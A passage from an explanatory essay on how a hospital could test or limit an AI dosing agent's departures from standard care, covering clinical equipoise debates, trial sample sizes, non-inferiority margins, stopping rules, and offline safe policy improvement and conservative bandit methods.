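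In the fictional hospital, doctors gave the higher dose to only 4% of patients. That small share could be enough for equipoise if the doctors who chose the higher dose had reasons that other experts would respect, but not if they had misread the dosing chart.

London considers an objection that applies rather well to AI. One could average all the experts' opinions into a single probability, treat it as the view of one well-informed agent, and stop the trial as soon as that agent leans toward a treatment. London replies that averaging can produce odd advice. Suppose one expert gives a 90% probability to each of two claims, that the higher dose is better and that Beijing is hot today, while another expert gives 10% to each. The average is 50% for both claims. But learning that Beijing is hot raises the averaged probability that the higher dose is better to 82%, although both experts consider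 the weather irrelevant to the dose.

The jump is less absurd than it sounds, because the first expert has just made a better forecast than the second. London's practical reply is stronger. Doctors do not have to follow the average, so if the trial stops when the average slightly favors one dose, those who prefer the other will keep giving it, and nobody will find out whether they are right. London also argues that experts who all change their minds quickly are more likely to settle on a wrong answer after a chance result. He leaves open when a stubborn minority stops being reasonable, and notes that such minorities are sometimes right.

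### Miller and Brody's critique

The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody would give up equipoise altogether. In *A critique of clinical equipoise*, they argued that research and treatment are different activities and need different ethical rules, and they developed the argument in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007). Both sides agree that a trial needs an "honest null hypothesis", meaning that nobody yet knows the answer to its question. Defenders of equipoise add that no participant should get a treatment known to be worse than standard care. Miller and Brody point out that the second requirement does not follow from the first. In a trial of a new antidepressant against a placebo, it may be unknown whether the drug beats the placebo, but the placebo group is certainly going without drugs that work.

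Miller and Brody also think equipoise gives a strange picture of a doctor's duty, because a good doctor treating a patient does not toss a coin to choose the drug and then avoid finding out which drug it was. Trials may also include extra blood tests, scans or spinal taps that do not benefit the participants. Defenders of equipoise accept these procedures if researchers keep the risks low and the knowledge is worth having. Miller and Brody ask why that test shouldn't apply to the treatments as well. They would allow a trial if it asks a valuable question in a sound way, does not expose participants to excessive risk, and does not exploit them. Avoiding exploitation includes selecting participants fairly and obtaining their consent.

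The best-known replies come from Charles Weijer and Paul Miller (not the Miller who wrote with Brody). In *Rehabilitating Equipoise* (2003), they defend both older versions, but for different decisions. A review board should use Freedman's to decide whether a trial may begin, and a doctor should use Fried's to decide whether to offer a particular patient a place in it. This keeps the doctor loyal to the patient, but it brings back some of the fragility that Freedman wanted to remove. A doctor who firmly preferred one treatment could not enroll anyone, even if an equally good doctor preferred the other.

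Weijer also argued that doctors do not always treat minor conditions such as hay fever, so a placebo need not violate any duty to those patients. Miller and Brody answer that Freedman, Weijer and their colleagues had already rejected that exception, arguing that people who see a doctor about an allergy want it treated.

Many of these arguments rest on the duty a doctor owes a patient, which may seem to have little force if software chooses the treatment. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* instead bases equipoise on the trust between research subjects and the state. It does so because researchers in cluster trials randomize whole groups, such as villages or clinics, and often have no doctor-patient relationship with the people involved. On that basis, patients keep the protection of equipoise when an agent does the dosing.

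The two positions lead to different answers if the hospital also wants to test half the standard dose, purely to learn how the drug works. Suppose every expert expects the half dose to succeed in about 65% of cases, which would mean about 15 extra failures among 290 patients. No expert would recommend it, so equipoise rules it out. Miller and Brody could allow it if failures were mild and easy to treat, and if patients knowingly agreed.

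Their position makes sense when the possible harm is that small. It is also useful when earlier use has already convinced most doctors that a new treatment works. Wendler and colleagues cite Miller and Brody for the view that a randomized trial can still be ethical in that case if it is valuable and not too risky. But this test doesn't specify how much extra risk a given amount of knowledge justifies, and a company that hopes to sell the agent has a reason to put a high value on the knowledge. Equipoise is the safer default for an agent's departures because experts with no stake in the agent can check it without having to decide how much risk the knowledge justifies. London adds that even if research must rely partly on participants' altruism, it should rely on it no more than necessary.

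### How often new treatments win

Random assignment would be hard to defend if new treatments nearly always turned out to be better. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) examined how often they do. Researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished, so a count of published trials would overstate how often new treatments are better. The reviewers therefore looked for complete series of trials, recorded from the start whether or not they were later published. They found four, two in cancer, one in neurology and one covering mixed diseases. Together they included 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients.

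Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and few did much better. For the trials' main outcomes, the pooled odds or hazard ratio was 0.91 (99% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95). A ratio below 1 means bad outcomes were less common with the new treatment. For death, the ratio was 0.95 (0.92 to 0.98). In the dosing case, an odds ratio of 0.91 would raise the success rate from 70% to about 72%. The agent calculated a ten-point gain, which is about five times as large.

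Success rates had not changed in half a century, but the review covered less than 1% of all randomized trials and none with commercial funding. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of published trials in which new treatments did better in 74% of trials with for-profit sponsors and 56% of the others. Companies may choose more promising treatments to test, but they may also test them against weaker alternatives or publish selectively. In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*, only 40% of 297 trials designed to show superiority did so. That figure is lower partly because it counts only statistically significant advantages, whereas the review counted advantages of any size.

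An untested departure therefore has roughly even odds of beating accepted practice, and an agent's raw ideas perhaps have worse odds. Experts and funders had already judged the treatments in the review worth a trial, while an agent may generate hundreds of proposals that nobody has screened. An agent could be better than people at predicting which ideas will work, but it would need a record of tested proposals to show this.

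A modest prior affects the size of the expected gain more than its direction. Suppose the true success rates of new doses cluster around 71% with a standard deviation of five points, so that 58% of new doses beat the standard one. Combining this prior with 32 successes in 40 gives an 87% probability that the higher dose is better. But the expected gain drops from ten percentage points to between four and five, because part of an impressive early result is usually luck.

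### How many patients the trial needs

The usual formula for the number of patients in each of two equal groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the two-sided 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell 70% from 80%, the hospital needs

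7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290 patients per group

or about 580 in all. At 1,000 patients a year, it could recruit them in seven months. If the higher dose really works 80% of the time, the 290 patients on the standard dose will have 29 fewer successes than they would have had on the higher one. If it works only 60% of the time, the trial will cause 29 extra failures.

The hospital needs a standard-dose group because the 70% figure comes from past records, and patients who join a trial may be healthier or get closer attention. If the hospital could rely on that figure, it could skip the standard-dose group and enroll only about 150 patients, all on the higher dose. The other 430 patients are needed to make the comparison fair.

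The trial is also too small to reliably detect a more modest gain. With 290 patients per group, it has only a 27% chance of detecting a five-point improvement. An 80% chance would require about 1,250 patients per group, which would take the hospital two and a half years to recruit. Ten similar hospitals using the same agent could recruit them in three months.

### Non-inferiority margins

A trial of this kind puts the burden of proof on those who want the higher dose. If they fail to meet it, one dose may still be better than the other, because the trial may have been too small to show the difference. *Evidence-Based Toxicology* notes that people often take such a result to mean that the two doses are equally good.

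A non-inferiority trial has to show only that the new treatment is not worse than the standard by more than a chosen margin, which largely determines how many patients the trial needs. The insulin trial by Ying and colleagues used a margin of 6 percentage points.

| What the trial must show | Assumed true success rates | Patients per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new dose is better | 80% against 70% | 290 |
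| It is not worse by 10 points or more | 70% on both | 330 |
| It is not worse by 5 points or more | 70% on both | 1,320 |

A wide margin in a non-inferiority trial shifts part of the burden of proof onto accepted practice, since patients could then receive a slightly worse dose. That can be reasonable if the new treatment is cheaper, safer or easier to take. The higher dose has none of these advantages, so the hospital should require proof that it works better. A lower dose with fewer side effects would be a good candidate for a non-inferiority trial.

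Repeated non-inferiority trials can gradually lower the standard. If each version of an agent is allowed to be five percentage points worse than the last, two updates could lower the success rate from 70% to 60% even though both new versions passed their trials. Developers should compare each version with the original standard or with the best version so far. Miller and Brody raise another problem. With conditions such as depression, many people improve on a placebo, so if a new drug does about as well as the old one, both may have worked, or neither may have.

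### Stopping early

Checking the results during a trial can spare patients from a bad treatment, but each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. If researchers test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, two identical treatments will appear to differ about 14% of the time. An agent that ran the same test after every patient would find a difference between identical doses if the trial went on long enough.

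Stopping rules correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. One common rule, named after the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, is strictest at the beginning and close to an ordinary test at the end. If the hospital checked once before the end, when each group had 145 patients, it would stop the trial under an ordinary test for a difference of about 10 points. The O'Brien–Fleming rule would require about 14 points at that check and about 7 at the end.

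Researchers often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. This protects the patients in the trial and favors accepted practice, since stopping for harm returns everyone to the standard dose. Freedman would let judgment override such rules in unusual cases. He saw no good reason to continue a trial merely to reach an arbitrary statistical threshold if the results would already convince every open-minded clinician. The agent's developer should not make that judgment, because the developer may have a stake in the outcome.

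### Adaptive assignment

In a trial with response-adaptive randomization, the odds of getting each treatment change as results come in. The hospital might begin by giving each dose to half of the patients, then give the higher dose to two-thirds of new patients if early results favor it. The burden of proof then shifts gradually, because the higher dose becomes the more common treatment before anyone has proved that it is better.

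Critics say that once the odds change, the trial knowingly gives some people the worse treatment. London answers that the odds in his model represent not anyone's belief but the chance that a patient would meet a doctor from each school of thought in an ideal health system, where doctors change their minds at different speeds as evidence arrives. A two-to-one split is acceptable as long as informed experts still recommend each dose. *The Real‐World Ethics of Adaptive‐Design Clinical Trials* also defends clinical equipoise as the standard for such trials, and observes that arguments about their ethics tend to focus on theoretical equipoise.

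The practical objections are more serious here. London reports an apparent consensus that adaptive assignment is less efficient than equal groups when a trial compares only two treatments. If the hospital gave the higher dose to two-thirds of patients throughout, it would need about 680 patients instead of 580 for the same power. Each patient's result also takes a month, so more than 80 patients would join before the first result arrived. If patients were healthier later in the year, when more of them were getting the higher dose, that dose would look better than it was unless the researchers corrected for the change. Adaptive assignment is more useful when a trial compares several doses and results come quickly.

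### Trials of AI-guided care

The Swedish MASAI trial, whose main results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026, tested a clearer departure from accepted practice than the insulin trial did. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and most mammograms with low scores went to a single radiologist.

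The researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit met the requirement that the AI group's rate be less than 20% higher than the other group's. AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%. A non-inferiority test suited this trial because the departure had that separate benefit, and because even at the upper limit there would be only about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

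*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI system could reduce deaths. The system read electrocardiograms from nearly 16,000 hospital patients in Taiwan and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying if they were in the group assigned to alerts. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction ran from 1% to 30%, so the benefit is likely but its size is very uncertain. Doctors decided what to do after each alert, and the trial can't show which of their decisions helped.

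Trials like these test a whole system, which is the right test for a hospital deciding whether to install it, but they are an inefficient way to find out whether an agent's departures are sound. Suppose an agent recommends the usual treatment for 90% of patients and departs from it for the other 10%, and its departures raise the success rate among those patients from 70% to 80%. Across all patients, the success rate then rises only from 70% to 71%, and a trial would need about 65,000 patients to detect that difference.

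The hospital could instead have the agent and a doctor each record a choice for every patient, and randomize only when they disagree. It would then need to randomize about 580 patients, and would have to record choices for about 5,800 to find them. Before each patient is randomized, a reviewer would have to confirm that informed experts support each choice for that patient, because a disagreement between one doctor and one program doesn't show that experts disagree.

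## Calculating from past records whether a departure is safe

A randomized trial of the higher dose would take the hospital more than seven months, and half its patients would get whichever dose proved worse. The hospital already has records of 1,000 patients, which a program could analyze in seconds without risk to anyone. Researchers call this offline or batch reinforcement learning, because the program learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out.

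Safe policy improvement sets such a program a precise task. Given records of a baseline policy π_b, it must find a new policy π such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

return of π ≥ return of π_b − ζ

Suppose the hospital sets δ at 0.05 and ζ at 0.02. Across the sets of records that chance could have produced, a method that meets this standard will choose a policy whose success rate is more than two percentage points below the baseline's at most 5% of the time. A policy that is safe in this sense can still be slightly worse than the baseline on average, and it can harm a particular patient whom the baseline would have cured.

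### Earlier methods

Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, improves a policy by mixing a little of a new policy into the old one. If the share of the new policy is small and the program has measured the new actions' advantage accurately, the result is very likely to be better than the old policy. But Laroche and colleagues point out that the program has to act to take those measurements, and that it must be able to restart from chosen situations any number of times. A hospital can't do this, because it can't return a patient to an earlier condition to try a different dose.

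In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues published high-confidence methods that work from fixed records. They use importance sampling, which weights each recorded history by how many times as likely it would have been under the new policy as under the old one. The hospital's doctors gave the higher dose to 4% of patients. A new policy of giving it to everyone would make each patient 25 times as likely to get it, so the 40 patients who got it each have a weight of 25, and the other 960 have a weight of zero. Treatment succeeded for 32 of the 40, so the estimated success rate is 32 × 25 / 1,000, or 80%. The program then calculates a lower confidence limit for the success rate and adopts the new policy only if that limit is high enough.

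Importance sampling doesn't require a model of how patients' conditions change, but it works badly for long treatments because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to make each of ten recorded choices, that patient's record has a weight of 1,024 and can dominate the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data these methods need grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

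Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) started instead from a model of how patients respond. Records never determine such a model exactly, so they considered every model M that the records leave plausible and looked for the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline:

max over π of min over M of [return of π in M − return of π_b in M]

This measure compares the two policies within the same model. Suppose the records don't reveal whether future patients will be healthy or sick. The baseline would succeed with 70% of healthy patients or 60% of sick ones, and a new policy with 75% or 65%. The new policy is five points better in either case, even though its worst result (65%) is below the baseline's best (70%). Petrik and colleagues also proved that finding the best policy by this measure is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

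### How SPIBB chooses a policy

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method from Laroche and colleagues, searches only among policies that can be compared reliably with the baseline, rather than trying to find the best policy overall. It has four steps.

1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. Mark a state-action pair as uncertain if its count is below a chosen threshold.
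3. Copy the baseline's probability for every uncertain pair.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat until nothing changes.

An action's value is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterward. Suppose a state has three possible doses, A, B and C, and value is a recovery score from 0 to 1. Doctors started using B and C only recently, so these doses appear less often in the records than in current practice.

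| | Dose A | Dose B | Dose C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Records | 500 | 60 | 4 |
| Estimated value | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Unconstrained learner's policy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SPIBB's policy, with a threshold of 50 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An unconstrained learner gives everyone dose C based on the records of four patients. SPIBB keeps the probability of C at 0.1 and gives B with probability 0.9. If those four patients were lucky and C is worth only 0.40, the unconstrained policy is worth 0.40, SPIBB's is worth 0.742 and the baseline is worth 0.694. SPIBB's policy still beats the baseline because both give C to one patient in ten, so C adds the same amount to each. The estimated gain over the baseline is 0.048 whatever C is worth.

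SPIBB therefore requires anyone who wants to use C more often to justify it. It protects A much less. Because dose B has passed the threshold and its estimate of 0.78 is higher than A's 0.70, SPIBB moves all of A's probability to B. It would do the same if B's estimate were 0.701. The threshold sets how much evidence is needed about each dose, but not how clearly one dose must beat another.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may reduce the probability of a rare action but never increase it. With the values in the table, it chooses the same policy as SPIBB. If C's estimated value were 0.20, SPIBB would still give C to one patient in ten, while the variant would drop it and give everyone B. The variant has no proven guarantee, since four unlucky patients could eliminate a good dose. It still did better than SPIBB in most of the experiments, even in the worst runs. Competent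 people tend to use bad actions rarely, so a rare action with poor results is often a bad one. The variant lost its advantage when the records came from a policy that acted at random.

### The guarantee and the records it requires

For SPIBB with a threshold of N records, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the baseline by more than

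ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √[(2 / N) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)] − G

where V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. G is the new policy's estimated gain over the baseline. The rest of the formula allows for errors in the estimates. It shrinks as the threshold rises, but only with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many records.

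A similar formula gives the number of records at which even an unconstrained learner would be safe. Every state-action pair must appear at least

N = (8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)

times. Take a small problem with 10 states, 2 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum return of 1, and let ζ be 0.1 and δ be 0.05. The first factor is then 80,000 and the logarithm is 13.6, so N is about 1.09 million records for each of the 20 pairs.

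SPIBB's guarantee requires about 4.36 million records, without counting the estimated gain, because its proof has a larger constant. Laroche and colleagues suspect that one step of the proof is too cautious by a factor of two, and removing that factor would bring the number back to 1.09 million. Unlike the unconstrained learner, SPIBB keeps its guarantee when some pairs have too few records, because it copies the baseline for those pairs. But with a threshold of a million, it would copy the baseline nearly everywhere in any realistic hospital, so it would be safe but offer almost no improvement.

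The original dosing case is much simpler, and γ can again be 0. If the new policy gives everyone the higher dose, its estimated gain over the doctors' actual mix is 9.6 percentage points. To guarantee that the policy loses no more than 10 points, the hospital would need about 4,200 records of the higher dose, which would take about a century to collect at 40 a year. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the higher dose's success rate, required only about 150. Much of the difference arises because the theorem has to hold for every possible problem of a given size.

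*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of records required by tightening the proof, without changing the algorithm. Its analysis treats a dose that could lead to any of ten conditions as a series of yes-or-no questions: does the patient recover, and if not, does the patient stay stable, and so on. Errors are easier to limit when each question has only two answers. The required number of records then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, whereas under the older formula it grows almost in proportion to the number of states and reaches 25 million per state-action pair at 100 states.

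*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses known links between different parts of a problem. For example, if the same kidney function determines how fast patients clear a drug at every dose, records of one dose also contain information about the others. They report the same guarantees with multiple orders of magnitude less data. A hundredfold reduction would cut 1.09 million records to about 11,000, but only if the assumed link is real.

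### Experiments with much lower thresholds

In practice, researchers ignore the formula and choose a threshold that works. Laroche and colleagues reported results for thresholds between 5 and 20. Their simplest test was a five-by-five grid in which a program earns 1 for reaching the far corner and moves in the direction it chose only 75% of the time. No return in this task can exceed 1, but with a threshold of 20 and δ at 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that the new policy's return is at most about 128 below the baseline's. Any evidence that the new policy is safe at that threshold therefore has to come from the experiments.

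Researchers generated 100,000 sets of records, trained a policy on each, and reported both the average score and the average of the worst 1% of runs. The worst-run average matters a great deal to a hospital, which has only one set of records and can't tell whether training on it will produce one of the worst policies. The baseline scored 0.4, and the best possible policy scored 0.6.

An unconstrained learner beat the baseline on average, but some of its policies were catastrophic, occasionally even when it had many records. Some actions appeared in the records only once or twice because the baseline rarely took them, so a single lucky result could make one look excellent. The worst 1% of SPIBB's policies did at least as well as the baseline, except with low thresholds and very few records. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was more cautious but still came close to the best possible score when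 it had many records.

A rival method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely recorded actions, did about as well on average but failed badly in some runs with little data. It also needed a precise penalty factor. It worked well at 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like the unconstrained learner, and at 0.004 the program stopped trying to reach the corner.

Laroche and colleagues also generated random problems with 50 states and set the threshold at 10. When the baseline was already close to the best possible policy, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was poor, copying it made SPIBB do worse than the unconstrained learner on small sets of records, both on average and in the worst runs.

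The hospital's 40 records exceed every threshold in the range these experiments used, 5 to 20, so SPIBB would give the higher dose to every patient in the group. With a threshold of 50, it would leave practice unchanged. Readers therefore learn little from a hospital's statement that its agent "uses safe policy improvement" unless the hospital also gives the threshold and explains why it chose that number.

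### A budget for error

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, since 49 records permit no increase and 51 permit a complete switch. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget. In each state x, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(x, a) × |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε

where the sum covers all the actions and e(x, a) measures the uncertainty about action a. That uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of records, so changes to well-recorded actions use up little of the budget ε.

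If e is 1 divided by the square root of the count, the uncertainties in the three-dose example are about 0.045 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.5 for C. A budget of 0.1 then allows a shift of 58 percentage points of probability from A to B, or 18 points from A to C. Both changes have an estimated gain of 0.046. C's estimated improvement over A is three times B's, but C has so little evidence that the budget allows only a smaller shift to it, which cancels the advantage. SPIBB would not allow any increase in C.

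On random problems with strong baselines, a fast version of the soft method beat SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the helicopter task described earlier, with the best setting, its worst 10% of runs averaged higher than the baseline did overall.

The proof was less successful because its main safety theorem assumes that uncertainty about the next state and action is never much larger than uncertainty about the current one. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption fails even in very simple problems. Suppose there are 1,000 records of a treatment that leads equally often to each of 100 complications. Each complication then has only about ten records, so the uncertainty about it is ten times as large as the uncertainty about the treatment. As patients' histories diverge, there are usually fewer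 records of each situation.

Scholl and colleagues repaired the guarantee by also requiring the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline in every state under the estimated model. They found that the proven limits still need huge amounts of data to be useful. A version of the method without a proof performed best in their experiments.

Nadjahi and colleagues also avoided the faulty assumption by improving the policy once and stopping. In their tests, these one-step versions were no safer and fell short of the best policy when there was plenty of data. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, studied the same choice by comparing one large step away from the recorded actions with four smaller steps, each starting from the policy before it. They used nine simulated walking and running tasks and methods that had no guarantee relative to a baseline.

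| How far the settings let the policy move | Average score, one step | Average score, four steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Moderately | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Far | 19.3 | 41.4 |

In the moderate and far ranges together, 53.7% of the one-step results scored below 20, compared with 25.0% of the four-step results. Small steps therefore helped mainly when the settings were too bold. With another learning method and records from expert policies, however, a single step kept a high score on two tasks while the scores of longer chains collapsed. An agent that learns from good doctors could also lose what it learned by trying to improve on it too many times.

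### Shields and learned models

SPIBB follows the baseline wherever the records contain too little data, so it keeps any dangerous actions the baseline takes there. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, which removes actions that might lead to states the designers have marked as unsafe. The program uses the records to calculate a range of plausible probabilities for each action's outcomes, then assumes the worst of them. If the chance of reaching an unsafe state in that worst case exceeds a limit, the shield blocks the action, even if the baseline uses it.

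The researchers tested the shield on four simulated problems, with thresholds of 3 or 7 records and 1,000 runs of each experiment. The largest was a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, in which the program had to reach a goal without meeting a ghost. In that game, the worst 1% of runs with the shield scored higher than the average run without it, regardless of the amount of data. On the smaller problems, the shield's advantage was greatest with few records and mostly disappeared with many.

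The shield would be most useful in a hospital against a few harms that everyone can name in advance, such as kidney failure. Designers have to mark the unsafe states and specify which changes of state are possible, so the shield cannot block a harm that nobody thought of. It can also block a treatment with a small risk and a large benefit. It applies its risk limit to each decision separately, so the total risk over a long stay can exceed the limit.

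All the counting methods struggle when states are images or long medical notes, because exact states almost never repeat. A program can instead train a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next and what reward will follow. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. The model may predict large rewards in situations the old policy almost never reached, where there was little data to correct it. It may also treat two situations as the same because the difference between them did not matter under the old policy, even though it matters a great deal under the new one.

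The second problem could easily arise with the higher dose. Suppose two kinds of patient respond identically to the standard dose, but the higher dose helps one kind and poisons the other. A model trained almost entirely on standard doses gets little training signal to distinguish them. Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze with the same structure, in which moving up at the end of one corridor earns a bonus and at the end of the other brings a large penalty. PPO, a widely used learning method, failed to distinguish the two corridors and scored about 4.8. Deep SPI learned to distinguish them and scored about 8. It also matched or beat PPO across 57 Atari games.

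Deep SPI achieves this by keeping each new policy close to the last one and then gathering new data. In its theory, one update can increase an action's probability only by a factor of less than 1/γ. With γ at 0.9, a dose that 4% of patients receive could rise to 4.4%, and reaching half of the patients would take about 24 updates, each with new patients. The method therefore learns by acting and can't settle the question from the hospital's existing 1,000 records.

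### How confounding could create the 80%

Every method so far assumes that patients with the same recorded state differ only by chance. If doctors chose the dose because of something they saw but didn't record, the comparison between doses is confounded, meaning it mixes the effect of the dose with the effect of what they saw.

Suppose that each of the hospital's 1,000 patients was either strong or frail, that nobody recorded which, and that doctors gave the higher dose mainly to strong patients.

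| Patients who did well | Standard dose | Higher dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 408 of 480 (85%) | 30 of 36 (83%) |
| Frail | 264 of 480 (55%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| All | 672 of 960 (70%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

In this example, the higher dose is slightly worse for both kinds of patient, but the agent can see only the bottom row, where the higher dose looks ten points better. If the percentages in the table are the true rates, giving everyone the higher dose would cure about 67% of patients, compared with about 70% if everyone got the standard dose.

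More records of the same kind would not help. With 4,000 patients on the higher dose instead of 40, the agent would pass almost any threshold and be very sure of a false conclusion. The guarantee's δ accounts for chance variation in the records but not for bias in how doctors chose doses. Raising the threshold does not protect against confounding either, unless it stops the agent from departing at all.

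Recording frailty would solve the problem in this example, because the agent would then treat strong and frail patients as separate states. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB would calculate that the standard dose does better for strong patients and would copy the doctors for frail ones, because only four frail patients had the higher dose. Sometimes earlier observations reveal what the current record omits. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) extends safe policy improvement to problems in which the program observes only part of the state, using policies with a limited memory. Memory helps if a frail patient's earlier results differ from a strong patient's, but not if nothing in the records reflects frailty.

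The hospital can also calculate how strongly doctors would have had to favor stronger patients for the higher dose to explain the result. If the two doses worked equally well, with success rates of 85% in strong patients and 55% in frail ones, the higher dose would still show an 80% success rate if 33 of the 40 patients were strong. That is quite plausible if doctors were cautious with the dose. In a few days, someone could read the 40 charts and interview the doctors who prescribed it, which would probably reveal more than a better algorithm.

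Some records are closer to a randomized trial than others. If patients see whichever doctor is on duty, and some doctors favor the higher dose for nearly everyone, who gets it depends largely on the duty schedule. The hospital could compare all of those doctors' patients with all of their colleagues' patients, as long as the doctors don't also differ in skill or in the hours they work. If the choice of dose depended mainly on the patient's condition, the hospital needs a randomized trial.

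Random assignment also gives every action plenty of records. When Laroche and colleagues used records from a policy that chose at random instead of from their baseline, the unconstrained learner became safe with 100 recorded histories. SPIBB still did better, although it was not completely safe when both the threshold and the number of histories were very low.

### Rewards and baselines that mislead

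Even unbiased records lead to a bad policy if the reward omits something important. Suppose the higher dose really does succeed 80% of the time but also destroys the kidneys of 2% of patients, which the standard dose never does. The agent's score counts only successes, so it rates the higher dose ten points better. If the hospital counted each kidney failure as a loss worth more than five successes, the standard dose would score higher. The hospital cannot get that figure from the records, however many it has, and an agent with a guarantee about the wrong score will confidently pursue that score.

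An average can hide harm here too. A policy that cured 12 more strong patients in every hundred but two fewer frail ones could pass any test based on the total number cured. A hospital that would not accept this has to set a separate limit on harm to frail patients, and it needs enough records of frail patients to check whether the policy meets that limit.

A policy guaranteed to be no worse than the baseline may still be useless if the baseline is a useless operation. In Peters's example, if every surgeon performs a radical mastectomy, the records contain no patients who had the lesser procedure. SPIBB then copies the surgeons' zero probability of choosing the lesser procedure, so it never recommends it.

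Past records are most useful when competent people already do different things, often enough for the results to be compared. They help least with correcting a mistaken practice that the whole profession agrees on. Even a large number of records won't help an agent that proposes something nobody has tried.

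## Limiting departures while the agent acts and learns

Suppose the agent proposes giving half of the higher dose in the morning and half in the evening, which no doctor at the hospital has ever done. SPIBB copies the doctors instead, so no patient gets the split dose and next year's records will contain no cases of it either.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) points out that data from an existing strategy may show accurately how well that strategy works but reveal little about actions unlike it. Someone has to try the split dose to learn how well it works, but the hospital can at least limit any harm from the attempts.

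### A budget for losses

In a bandit problem, a program chooses repeatedly among several actions and sees the reward only of the one it chose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a manager who wants such a program to test new content for a company's website. The company can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point, and ordinary bandit programs experiment wildly at first. Wu and colleagues therefore require that after every round t

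m₁ + m₂ + … + m_t ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the expected rewards of the actions chosen so far, μ₀ is the expected reward of the default action, and α is the fraction of the default's reward that the company is willing to lose. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the program's budget.

With α at 5% and a standard dose that works 70% of the time, the agent's expected successes must never fall below 0.665 per patient. Each patient on the standard dose adds 0.70 − 0.665 = 0.035 to the budget. A departure that might fail every time uses up 0.665, the amount that 19 patients on the standard dose add. The agent may therefore depart in at most one decision in 20.

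The allowance grows if the hospital knows something about the departure. Suppose a share f of patients get a departure that works at least a fraction m of the time. The limit then requires

0.70(1 − f) + mf ≥ 0.665, so f ≤ 0.035 / (0.70 − m)

and with m at 0.50, f can be as high as 17.5%.

| Lowest plausible success rate of the departure | Cost to the budget | Largest share of patients who may get it |
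| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.665 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.165 | 17.5% |
| 61% | 0.055 | 39% |
| 66.5% | 0 | 100% |

The 61% in the table is the lower limit that Hoeffding's inequality gave for the original higher dose, based on 40 records. If the observed rate stayed at 80%, about 82 records would raise that lower limit to 66.5% and remove the restriction altogether, whereas proving the higher dose better took about 150. The conservative limit therefore requires less proof than a rule that the departure must be better, and it allows some departures before there is any proof.

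Those figures apply to a hospital that checks the records once. An agent that checks after every patient needs wider margins, as a trial with repeated checks does. The simplest formula in Wu and colleagues, adjusted for outcomes that are either success or failure, gives a lower limit of 38% from 40 records. The agent could then use the higher dose for about 11% of patients.

The Conservative UCB program begins each round by finding the action that would be best if every uncertain estimate turned out as well as the data plausibly allow. It then recalculates its budget as if every uncertain estimate had turned out badly. If the budget would stay at or above zero, it takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

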